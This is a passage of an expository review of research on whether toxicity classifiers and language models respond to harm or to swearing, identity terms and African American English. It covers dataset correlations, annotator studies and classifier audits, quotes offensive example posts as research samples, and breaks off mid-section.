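# Do Language Models Encode Toxicity as Harm, or as Swearing, Identity Words and Dialect?

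## What toxicity labels, dialect features and probes are

Toxicity detection is the automatic scoring of text for rudeness, abuse and hatred. Websites use it to moderate comments, and developers of large language models use it to filter training data and grade their models' output. Classifiers do this scoring. They are programs that learn from texts people have labelled and then label or score new ones. Language models not built for this task also distinguish toxic from non-toxic text in their internal computations. It is unclear which properties of the text either kind of system uses to make the distinction.

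*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), a rating study, includes the post "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt", which harms nobody despite the swear word. Another post in the study, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", demeans Black people without swearing. A system that gives the first post a higher toxicity score has learned to treat swearing as a sign of toxicity. People can recognize offensive posts that contain no swearing. When 641 people rated the offensiveness of 15 posts on a five-point scale, the anti-Black posts, none of them vulgar, averaged 3.85 among Black raters and 3.59 among white raters.

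### Toxicity, hate speech and harm

Much of the research takes its idea of toxicity from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary whose free Perspective API has scored comments since 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the API. Of these, 29 used it to filter the training data of language models and 61 to evaluate the models.

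That definition covers a comment's manner and its effect on the conversation, but not whether the comment harms anyone. If people slander an absent group among others who share their prejudice, nobody may leave. The effect on the conversation is also uncertain. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there, and they conclude that the same content repels some readers and engages others. They add that Jigsaw's public definition requires both rudeness and an expectation that people will leave, but its annotation scheme let raters apply the label for either one alone.

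Jigsaw's public dataset of about 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a defunct discussion platform, has a graded toxicity label for each comment. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019) explains that raters could call a comment "toxic" (unreasonable or rude enough to make one somewhat likely to leave the discussion) or "very toxic" (severely hateful, or disrespectful enough to make one very likely to leave). The score is the share of raters who chose either label, so 0.5 means that half of them objected, not that the comment is half as bad as the worst. Roughly 8% of the comments count as toxic at a threshold of 0.5. Perspective also gives scores from 0 to 1, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, these correspond neither to a comment's severity nor to agreement among raters.

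Perspective is still in service as of October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day. Its definition of toxicity will still matter after that, because datasets and benchmarks will still contain its labels.

Hate speech is narrower than toxicity in one respect, since it targets people or groups because of a protected characteristic such as race or religion, while toxicity covers rude language in general. Researchers often conflate the two. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) use the terms interchangeably, though they note that the definitions do not quite align. They also merge the "abusive" and "hateful" tweets of a widely used dataset into a single toxic class of 32,000.

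Harm is different again. It is a matter of what a text does to someone: attacking, demeaning or threatening a person or a group, or inciting others against them. A threat to a neighbour over a parking space is harm without being hate speech, and the remark about black doctors is harm without being rude in tone. Swearing at a mosquito bite may strike a strict reader as rude, hence toxic, and is neither of the others. (Papers on bias also speak of "representational harms", by which they mean what a *system* does to people when it treats their way of speaking as deviant. That is a separate use of the word.)

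### African American English and its detection in tweets

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, which many Black Americans speak. Some papers call it AAL or AAVE, and most compare it with Standard American English (SAE). Not every African American speaks it, and not everyone who speaks it is African American. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, trace the recognition of AAE as a rule-governed system, as opposed to a deficient form of the standard, to the linguist William Labov's work of 1972. They examine five features, of which four will do here:

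- **Habitual "be".** "He be walking to school" means that he regularly walks to school, not that he is on his way now.
- **Absent copula.** A form of "to be" drops out, as in "she fun". The omission is optional: the linguist Lisa Green, in *Predicative noun phrases*, lists both "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher" as AAE sentences.
- **Negative concord.** Several negative words express a single negation: "I ain't doing nothing wrong".
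- **Absent third-person "-s".** "When he come down here".

These features combine freely, and none of them is hostile. "She be telling people she eight" has both a habitual "be" and an absent copula, and means that she is always telling people she is eight. The example is also Green's, from *Uses of the habitual marker* in an online atlas of language structures.

These features are also rare in short stretches of speech. De Timmerman and colleagues had a linguist mark the five features in 500 conversational turns from interviews with AAE speakers. The most common, the absent copula, occurred in 32 turns, and multiple negation occurred in only 12. A single tweet by an AAE speaker can therefore easily contain no distinctive grammar, and a program guessing the tweet's dialect would then have to rely on other cues.

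What most studies of toxicity go by is a statistical model from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Twitter does not record race, so they used geography. They took 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million US users had sent in 2013 with a location attached, and looked up the census block group of each tweet, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. For every user they averaged four percentages over these areas: non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian. The model then learns a separate word distribution for each of the four categories by assigning every word of every tweet to one of them, over and over, until the assignments settle. Leaving out small smoothing terms, the probability that a word w in message m by user u belongs to category k is proportional to

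(N_wk / N_k) × (N_mk + α · π_uk)

The first factor is the share of all words in category k that are the word w. In the second factor, N_mk is the number of other words in the same tweet currently assigned to k, and π_uk is the share of group k in the user's neighbourhoods. The constant α sets the neighbourhood's weight. With α set to 10 and tweets averaging 9.4 words, the neighbourhood counted about as much as the rest of the tweet. The tweet's AAE probability is the share of its words that end up in the Black-aligned category. For a new tweet without a location, the model starts with equal weights for the four categories, so the result depends only on the words.

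Blodgett and colleagues checked the result against what linguists already knew about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as probable in the Black-aligned category as outside it, and "iont" (for "I don't") was 931 times as probable. Habitual "be" before a verb was about 12 times as frequent in the tweets of strongly Black-aligned users as in those of strongly white-aligned users. So the model can find AAE across many tweets, but its estimate for a single text is much less reliable.

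The census figures describe neighbourhoods, not individual authors, and Blodgett and colleagues call them a rough proxy for an author's likely demographics. The model also counts words individually and ignores grammar. It cannot detect the missing verb in "She a teacher", because everybody uses those three words.

The model makes more errors outside Twitter. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied it to C4, a large corpus of web pages, and asked three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics to check texts it had classed as AAE. The annotators found AAE features in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave more than 0.9. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The model was trained on tweets, which are very different from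 web pages, so these figures do not apply to Twitter, but they show that a high probability does not guarantee that a text contains AAE features.

For the study of toxicity, the most awkward error is that profanity may count as evidence of dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) raises the possibility that the model infers race partly from the same words that mark a tweet as abusive. The word lists of Blodgett and colleagues support this to some extent, since the spellings "axx" and "bxtch" are among their strongly Black-aligned words. A tweet with such a spelling is more likely to count as both AAE and toxic, so some of the association between the two comes from profanity being counted in both measures.

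### Representations, probes and directions

Labels and dialect scores describe texts. To study how a language model processes a text, researchers examine the model's internal computations. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands long) for every token. This vector is the token's representation at that layer. To get one vector for the whole text, researchers commonly use the last token's vector or average the vectors of all the tokens.

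A linear probe is a simple classifier that they train on these vectors while leaving the model itself unchanged. They collect the representations of many labelled texts at one layer and fit a weight vector w and a constant b, so that the score

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

comes out positive for toxic texts and negative for the others as often as possible. Here h(x) is the representation of text x, and the dot stands for multiplying each of its numbers by the corresponding weight and adding up the products. If representations had only two numbers, a text at (3, 1) with weights (2, −4) and b = −1 would score 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, and the probe would class it as toxic.

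Each representation can also be thought of as a point in space. Moving the point along w raises its score, while moving it at right angles to w doesn't change the score. The direction of w is called the toxicity direction. Subtracting the average representation of the non-toxic texts from that of the toxic texts also gives a toxicity direction and takes less computation, but the two methods can give different directions.

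If a probe classifies new texts accurately, the labels can be predicted linearly from that layer. Its accuracy doesn't show which property of the texts makes this possible, or whether the model relies on the probe's direction when it writes. The labels record what raters reported, and the probe uses whatever in the representation predicts those reports. The model could represent harm well along a different direction that the probe doesn't use.

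### What a toxicity signal might track

The main concern throughout is confounds, which are features that correlate with the toxic label in the data but are not what the label is meant to record. Among the Civil Comments that raters also checked for mentions of social groups, Reichert and colleagues found that 14.9% of comments that mentioned a group were labeled toxic, compared with 6.8% of those that did not. Mentioning a group is not rude, but it predicts the label, as AAE features do in some datasets, so a classifier or probe can lower its error by using it. Profanity is a confound if people read the label as a measure of harm, but not if the label is meant to record rudeness, because swearing is part of rudeness.

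A signal that separates toxic from non-toxic text could track **which words occur**, **who speaks or is spoken about**, or **what the text does to someone**. Zhou and colleagues divide the suspect words into swear words that name no group, identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim", and slurs, including reclaimed ones such as "queer", which members of the targeted group use without hostility. Clues to who speaks or is spoken about include dialect and mentions of religion. The natural way to distinguish the three possibilities is to use minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ in one controlled respect.

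| Pair | What changes | What stays the same | A shift in score points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My foot hurts" / "My foot fucking hurts" | A swear word | Speaker's dialect; nobody harmed | Words |
| "She is a teacher" / "She a teacher" | Dialect | Meaning; no offensive word | Who speaks |
| "He prays at the church" / "He prays at the mosque" | The group spoken of | No identity term; nobody harmed | Who is spoken of |
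| "It is wrong to refuse Muslims a job" / "It is right to refuse Muslims a job" | What the sentence does to Muslims | Group named; no swear word | Harm |

In the teacher pair, the AAE version differs only in dropping a word, so an added word cannot explain a higher score. In the pair about jobs, the harmless sentence contains the negative word "wrong", so a signal that only followed unpleasant vocabulary would rank it as more toxic than the harmful one.

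Other pairs are harder to interpret. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic, but only 3% when "French man" replaced "Black woman". Neither sentence harms anyone, so harm can't explain the difference. But we can't tell from this pair whether Perspective reacted to the word "Black" or to Black speakers. The church and mosque pair has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because changing the group always means changing a word. Only a shift that persists across many wordings is strong evidence of a reaction to the group itself.

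The two posts about mosquito bites and doctors distinguish a signal for swear words, which ranks the mosquito post higher, from a signal for harm, which ranks the doctor post higher. But a signal for any mention of Black people also ranks the doctor post higher. Separating that signal from the one for harm requires another sentence that mentions Black doctors and demeans nobody.

Whether a message is harmful can depend on who wrote it. The same message with a reclaimed slur can be friendly from a member of the group and an attack from an outsider. Perspective isn't given the author's identity, so it has to give both versions the same score.

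## Evidence from annotated data: where the correlations come from

Like Perspective, the people who label training data usually get only the text of a post, with no information about its author. Several studies have measured how strongly the resulting labels correlate with AAE, and a good part of that correlation comes from how researchers built the datasets.

### Dialect and labels in two Twitter datasets

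*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets. The first comes from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017), for which online workers sorted about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. The second comes from *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018), which used the labels hateful, abusive, spam and normal. Sap and colleagues used the word-based model of Blodgett, Green and O'Connor to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African American English (AAE), then correlated that probability with each label. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

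| Dataset | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.420 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.057 |
| Davidson | Neither | 4,163 | −0.414 |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.355 |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.141 |
| Founta | Spam | 14,030 | −0.102 |
| Founta | Normal | 53,851 | −0.307 |

They then trained a neural classifier on each dataset and compared its errors on held-out tweets. The Davidson classifier labelled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The Founta classifier labelled 26.0% of non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, against 4.5% of white-aligned ones. It also labelled 30.5% of spam, abusive and hateful tweets in white-aligned English as normal, against 4.2% of those in AAE.

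This does not show up in overall accuracy, which on the Davidson data was higher for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for white-aligned ones (87.5%). *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) attributes this to the labels in the test set. There, 97% of AAE tweets were labelled toxic, compared with 83% of all tweets in the dataset, so a program that called every AAE tweet toxic would have been right 97% of the time. In the Founta test set, 71% of AAE tweets were labelled toxic, compared with 32% of all tweets in that dataset.

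The 46.3% figure is also less certain than it looks, because the Davidson test set contained only 49 AAE tweets labeled non-toxic. Xia and colleagues got 38.3% when they trained the same kind of classifier and chose the version with the fewest false positives on validation data. Both figures are still several times the rate for white-aligned tweets.

Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on tweets that nobody had labelled for toxicity. The Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. On tweets by survey participants who had reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. The smaller gap is unsurprising because AAE probability correlated only weakly (0.21) with self-reported race. Calling either gap a bias assumes that the average tweet is equally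 toxic in both dialects, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* reports gaps in the same direction for classifiers trained on five datasets.

### Which words carry the correlation

Sap and colleagues tested whether any single word was producing these correlations. For each word in the vocabulary, they recomputed the correlations without the tweets that contained it. Almost all of them held up. The correlation between AAE and the abusive label even rose without the tweets containing "fucking", because that word strongly predicts the label but isn't typical of AAE. The one exception was the correlation between AAE and the hateful label in the Founta data, which fell from 0.141 to 0.047 without tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a", a reclaimed slur.

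This check cannot rule out that several words produce a correlation together, because leaving out one swear word leaves all the others in. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) looked at groups of words instead in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*. A topic model learns which words tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of the resulting topics. Their model also estimates how each topic's share varies with a text's label and AAE probability. They merged the hateful and abusive labels, removed spam and duplicates from the Founta data, and fitted 30 topics to the remaining 75,023 tweets.

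Two topics were especially common in tweets labelled abusive. One contains words such as "ass", "bitch" and the reclaimed slur. Its share rises steeply with AAE probability, and it makes up more than half of the content of a tweet whose probability is about 80%. In one typical example, the writer swears about dusty Mississippi but has to be there for the occasion. Davidson and Bhattacharya doubt that such tweets were meant as abuse, although they also found a racist imitation of AAE among them. The other topic contains "fuck" and "asshole", and its typical tweets include pornography, angry outbursts and personal attacks, including a wish to kill someone. This topic is almost absent from tweets labelled normal, and it becomes less common as AAE probability rises.

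So the abusive label covers at least two kinds of tweet, and the kind that includes personal attacks is not the one associated with AAE. One weakness in this evidence is that Davidson and Bhattacharya named each topic from its top words and only ten tweets. Another, which they acknowledge, is that the dialect model may rely on the same cues as the annotators.

### Sampling posts by keyword

Founta and colleagues estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the label, so a random sample gives a classifier few examples of abuse to learn from. Researchers therefore look for posts that are likely to be abusive, and the easiest way is to search for offensive words.

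Davidson and colleagues used keywords to select their entire dataset. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of words that internet users have identified as hate speech. They then collected all 85.4 million tweets by the 33,458 users they had found, and drew about 25,000 at random from those that contained a listed term. By majority vote, coders labelled only 5% as hate speech and 76% as offensive. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared this dataset with two others and found that the more a dataset relied on keywords, the smaller its share of abuse relative to merely offensive posts.

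A search of this kind misses hostile tweets that contain no listed term, as well as ordinary AAE tweets about the weather or a late bus. A classifier would need both to learn about harm. Some of the non-toxic tweets that remain were collected only because they contain words that Hatebase happens to list, such as "charlie", "bird" and "yankees". Sap and colleagues found that a simple word-based classifier had learned to treat these words as evidence against toxicity. AAE tweets probably entered the sample more often through swear words and reclaimed slurs, which would explain why so few of them are labelled non-toxic.

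Founta and colleagues limited their preselection of tweets by hate words because they knew it biases a dataset. They drew 87.5% of their tweets at random and chose the other 12.5% for strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. At that rate, about 12,500 of the 99,996 tweets in one version of the dataset would be selected ones, yet annotators labeled 32,115 hateful or abusive. Keyword selection would then account for well under half of the toxic labels. The rest seem too many if 3% or less of random tweets are toxic, so either the annotators applied the labels generously or the released data contain more selected tweets than described.

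Sap and colleagues' results with Perspective also point to sampling. Perspective's toxicity scores correlated with AAE probability at 0.453 in the Founta data and 0.310 in the Davidson data, but at only 0.056 in 100,000 tweets drawn at random from the collection of Blodgett and colleagues. The same system scored all three sets, so the difference comes from the tweets. Some of the drop is expected, though, because toxicity scores vary less in a sample with few toxic tweets, which tends to weaken any correlation.

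Datasets collected in other ways have different confounds. In a third dataset that Sap and colleagues examined, one user wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two users wrote 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could score well on this dataset by recognizing how those three people write. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020), a review of 63 training datasets, calls nearly all of them "radically unrepresentative".

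### Annotators who do not know the dialect

Even in a random sample, annotators could misread AAE tweets and label them toxic. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. They asked workers whether each tweet seemed offensive to them, and whether it could seem offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, a second saw it with its estimated dialect, and a third saw it with the author's likely race. Five workers from each group rated each tweet.

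| Share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

With "no" coded as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average rating for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when annotators saw either kind of information. For "offensive to you", only the fall when they saw the author's likely race was statistically significant, from 0.33 to 0.25.

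The instructions in both conditions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and named the reclaimed slur and the suffix "-ass" as harmless in AAE or from Black speakers. The examples in the race condition included a tweet with the slur, already marked as not toxic. Part of the effect may therefore come from workers following guidance. Sap and colleagues add that people may adjust their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment still shows that the same words get different labels depending on what annotators know. It also shows that much of the offence remains, since workers still said in three in ten answers that the tweet could offend someone.

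*Annotators with Attitudes*, the later study with 641 raters and 15 posts, examined which annotators find which kinds of post offensive. Sap and colleagues chose five anti-Black posts without swearing, five AAE posts without swearing, and five posts with swear words but neither AAE nor anti-Black content. Raters scored how offensive and how racist each post was, and answered questions on seven attitudes, including a scale of racist beliefs with items such as "Racial minorities are getting too demanding in their push for equal rights."

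Raters with higher scores on that scale tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). For the AAE posts, scores correlated only very weakly with ratings of racism (0.09) and not significantly with ratings of offensiveness. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in ratings associated with racist beliefs, which is about 33% for the racism ratings of anti-Black posts and under 1% for those of AAE posts. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts.

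A second study in the same paper was closer to ordinary annotation, with 173 raters and 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post. AAE posts and anti-Black posts could now also contain swear words or slurs. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. They also rated AAE posts as more offensive, to a similar degree, but this fell just short of significance, and there was no significant link between racist beliefs and ratings of how racist the AAE posts were. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that people with racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) repeats this claim without giving the size of the effect. The evidence that prejudice makes annotators overlook anti-Black harm is much stronger than the evidence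 that it makes them flag AAE.

Offensive words seem to matter more than dialect. On average, the AAE posts without swearing were rated the least offensive of the three kinds, below the harmless posts with swear words. In the larger set, conservatives gave clearly higher racism ratings to AAE posts with the reclaimed slur. If so, an annotator's knowledge of a dialect would matter most for words that mean one thing inside a community and another outside it. Five posts per kind are too few to settle this, and no one in these studies varied a tweet's grammar while keeping its vocabulary fixed.

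### Questions about offence instead of harm

Even annotators who know a dialect well can produce a confounded label if they are asked about something other than harm. Xia and colleagues describe "abusive" in the Founta data as meaning strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language, and "offensive" in the Davidson data as meaning that a tweet contains offensive terms, which are not necessarily inappropriate. A tweet that swears about a mosquito bite can meet either definition.

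The correlations in the first table follow this division. AAE correlates with "offensive" and "abusive", the labels for rude language. It barely correlates with "hate speech" in the Davidson data, and its correlation with "hateful" in the Founta data nearly disappears without the reclaimed slur. Annotators could choose only one label per tweet, which complicates the comparison because they couldn't label an AAE tweet both offensive and hate speech.

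The wording of a question can affect annotators' answers more than information about the author does. In the experiment with 1,351 tweets, workers who saw only the tweet answered "yes" 26.9% of the time when the question was about themselves and 42.5% when it was about anyone. This difference of almost 16 points is larger than the effect of revealing the tweet's dialect or the author's likely race. Neither question was about whether the tweet attacked or demeaned a person.

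Better instructions help only if annotators follow them. Davidson and colleagues gave coders a definition of hate speech, told them to consider the context, and warned that no single word, however offensive, makes a tweet hate speech. Coders still applied the label to a tweet in which a user protested racism by asking why nobody boycotted the "racist 'redskins'". Davidson and colleagues suspect that the coders skimmed the tweets and picked out words.

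Some recent projects change the questions or the annotators. The annotation form in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) records how well annotators know AAE and includes a separate question on whether a tweet contains words that only look toxic, so researchers can separate how the words look from what the tweet means. *ModelCitizens* (2025) recruited 828 US annotators with eight identity groups in mind, which addresses misreadings of a community's language, but they still rate posts on a scale from benign to extremely toxic.

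### Whether profanity is a confound at all

A serious objection to treating the link with swearing as an error is that definitions of toxicity include rudeness, and many readers find swearing rude. Jigsaw's definition begins with rudeness, and Zhou and colleagues describe the task as flagging "rude, offensive, hateful, or toxic language". In the Founta data, they measured a correlation of 0.67 between the toxic label and the presence of swear words that don't name a group. On this view, a model that responds to swearing has learned what the label records, and anyone who wanted a detector of harm should have collected different labels.

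The objection is mostly right about profanity, so long as nobody uses the model's scores as a measure of harm, but it does not justify every way of tracking profanity. Raters in *Annotators with Attitudes* found anti-Black posts without swearing more offensive than harmless posts full of it, by more than two standard deviations. A model that ranks the mosquito post above the remark about black doctors therefore gets the order wrong even as a measure of offensiveness. Raters also disagreed about swearing. Those who valued tradition more found the vulgar posts more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), so a model trained to predict the label learns some readers' sense of manners. Jigsaw's definition also includes whether a comment is likely to drive people out of a conversation, and an expletive between friends may not do that.

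Unlike swear words, identity terms are not rude in themselves. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between them and the toxic label in the Founta data. In the Civil Comments data, however, mentions of social groups do predict the label. This correlation is a property of the sample, so a model that learns it will mislabel some harmless comments that mention, for example, a mosque.

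The same goes for grammar. "She a teacher" is no ruder than "She is a teacher", and the definitions don't treat a missing verb as disrespectful. They describe the comment, not the reader's opinion of its author's speech, so they don't justify a toxic label just because some readers react badly to AAE. The priming experiment is also evidence against defending the labels as a record of those reactions, since annotators called fewer AAE tweets offensive once they knew more about them.

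Reclaimed slurs fall in between, because whether they offend depends on the speaker. In the Founta data, potentially offensive words for minorities, including these slurs, had a correlation of 0.26 with the toxic label.

### From the labels to the model

All these correlations are in the data, so they show that a model could lower its error by using swear words, slurs or AAE vocabulary as a shortcut, but not that any particular model does. The false positive rates of Sap and colleagues are more direct evidence because they describe trained classifiers. When Zhou and colleagues relabelled tweets with their dialect in mind, the resulting classifier was less biased. But even a high false positive rate for AAE tweets doesn't show which words caused the errors. Xia and colleagues give the example of a harmless tweet that begins "I am hungry and I am dirty as hell bruh", which a classifier trained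 on such data labelled abusive. The classifier might have reacted to "hell", "bruh", "dirty" or the combination.

The size of a word's correlation with the toxic label in one dataset is also a poor guide to whether that word will mislead a given detector. Swear words have by far the strongest correlation in the Founta data. But Sabadin and colleagues point to results from HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate speech detectors, in which four models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. The same models, two fine-tuned language models and two commercial services, were right only about 18% to 40% of the time on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs.

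## Audits of classifiers on real posts by dialect and community

The false positive rates in the previous section come from the same datasets that supplied the training tweets. An audit runs a trained classifier on posts from elsewhere and compares how often it flags posts from different groups. This is closer to how platforms use classifiers, but usually nobody has labelled the posts for toxicity, so researchers can't tell which flags are errors.

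### Five classifiers on the same tweets

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, the 2019 audit by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, compared classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Two are the Davidson and Founta datasets. For the third, Waseem and Hovy searched for 17 terms and labelled 16,849 tweets for racism or sexism. For the fourth, Waseem had feminist and anti-racism activists label 6,909 tweets, some of which were also in the third dataset. For the fifth, Golbeck and colleagues used ten keywords and phrases to find 20,360 tweets, which they labelled as harassment or not.

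All five classifiers had the same simple design, which adds up learned weights for words and phrases of up to three words, so the differences between them should come from the training data.

The test tweets came from the collection of Blodgett and colleagues. A dialect estimate for one tweet is unreliable, so the researchers in the 2019 audit averaged the estimates over all of a user's tweets and kept users whose language was at least 80% Black-aligned or white-aligned. They repeatedly drew random samples from the resulting 1.1 million Black-aligned and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets. They repeated the comparison using only tweets with the reclaimed slur ending in "-a", and then using only tweets with "bitch". A ratio above 1 in the table means the classifier applied the label more often to Black-aligned tweets.

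| Training data and label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, with slur | Ratio, with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
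| Founta: hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The classifier trained on activists' labels still classified Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often. The only label that any classifier applied significantly less often to Black-aligned tweets was racism, from the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data (0.1% against 0.3%). Most of the racist examples in that dataset are anti-Muslim, so the classifier had learned little about anti-Black language.

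The gaps mostly shrink when every tweet contains the same keyword, but for the Davidson and Founta classifiers this is partly a ceiling effect. With their two labels combined, these classifiers flagged practically every tweet containing either word, whoever wrote it, so the rest of the tweet could affect only which label it got. The Founta classifier, for example, labeled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets with "bitch" hateful, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones, and labeled nearly all the others abusive. The Waseem and Golbeck classifiers flagged fewer of these tweets, so their remaining gaps are better evidence that other words, which may include more profanity, matter too.

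The two keywords cannot explain most of the original gap of 13.8 percentage points. The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech or offensive, compared with 8.4% of white-aligned ones. The slur appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing either word, the two words would account for at most about 3.5 points of the gap.

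### Real differences in hostility

A gap in flags is not necessarily a gap in errors. If h is the share of a group's posts that are really toxic, t the share of those that the classifier catches, and f its false positive rate, then

share flagged = h · t + (1 − h) · f

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, whoever writes them. It will flag 6.7% of posts from a group in which 2% are toxic, and 13.5% from a group in which 10% are. The second rate is about twice the first, a ratio similar to those in the table, even though the classifier's error rates are the same for both groups.

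Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber expected real differences to be in the opposite direction, because African Americans are often the targets of racism by white people. This is plausible for racist abuse, but it gives little reason to expect the same pattern for swearing or for hostility among people of the same race. Harassment also occurs within Black communities, including harassment of Black women and of Black disabled and LGBT people.

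Founta and colleagues estimate that at most 3% of tweets are abusive. Their classifier called 17.8% of Black-aligned tweets abusive. If the estimate held for both groups, at least 14.8% of Black-aligned tweets would be false positives, and most of the flagged white-aligned tweets would be errors too. A difference in real abuse could then explain no more than 3 of the 9.8 percentage points between the groups. But the estimate is for tweets in general, and one group's rate could be higher without changing the overall figure much.

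### Splitting dialect into words and grammar

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to find out which parts of AAE trigger the flags. They trained two classifiers, one on the Davidson data and one on the 50,487 Founta tweets they could still download. Both used BERT, a neural language model that processes each word in the context of the words around it. They then ran both on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' model gave an AAE probability of at least 0.9.

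Next they replaced swear words with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for the reclaimed slur. They compiled the swear words from a standard word list and from the tweets, and chose replacements with the help of a program that measures how similarly two words are used. They were able to do this for about 6,000 tweets, and classified each one before and after the change.

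| Classifier and label | All 50,000 tweets | Tweets with swearing | Same tweets, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: offensive | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson: hate speech | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta: abusive | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta: hateful | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Rewording removed about a third of the Davidson classifier's flags and two-fifths of the Founta classifier's, counting both labels for each. Flags for the hateful label fell the most, by four-fifths. This fits the earlier finding that a single reclaimed slur accounts for most of that label's correlation with AAE.

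More than half of the reworded tweets were still flagged, over twice the rate for the AAE tweets as a whole. Some of those flags may be reasonable. Both classifiers flagged "Brittany dry butt", which is still an insult without the swear word. Other flags seem to be triggered by words that aren't profane, as when both classifiers flagged the friendly "Nah you my man bruh".

The rewording also introduced problems. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 reworded tweets by hand, only 78% were free of swear words and had kept their meaning. One still had a swear word inside a hashtag. The Davidson classifier had left only about 80 of the 6,000 original tweets unflagged, and it flagged 58 of these after their swear words were removed. Some replacement words may trigger flags themselves, or slight changes to a sentence may be enough to change the classifier's decision.

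Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023), in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated this part of the study without access to the original code. Their classifiers also flagged fewer tweets after the swear words were replaced. The results depended heavily on which replacement words they used, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The reworded tweets made up 12% of the 50,000 AAE tweets and received roughly 40% to 45% of all the flags, so more than half of the flags fell on other tweets. Some of those tweets probably contained swear words that the procedure couldn't replace, but the number is unknown.

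For grammar, Harris and colleagues made lists of phrases in four categories and searched the tweets for them:

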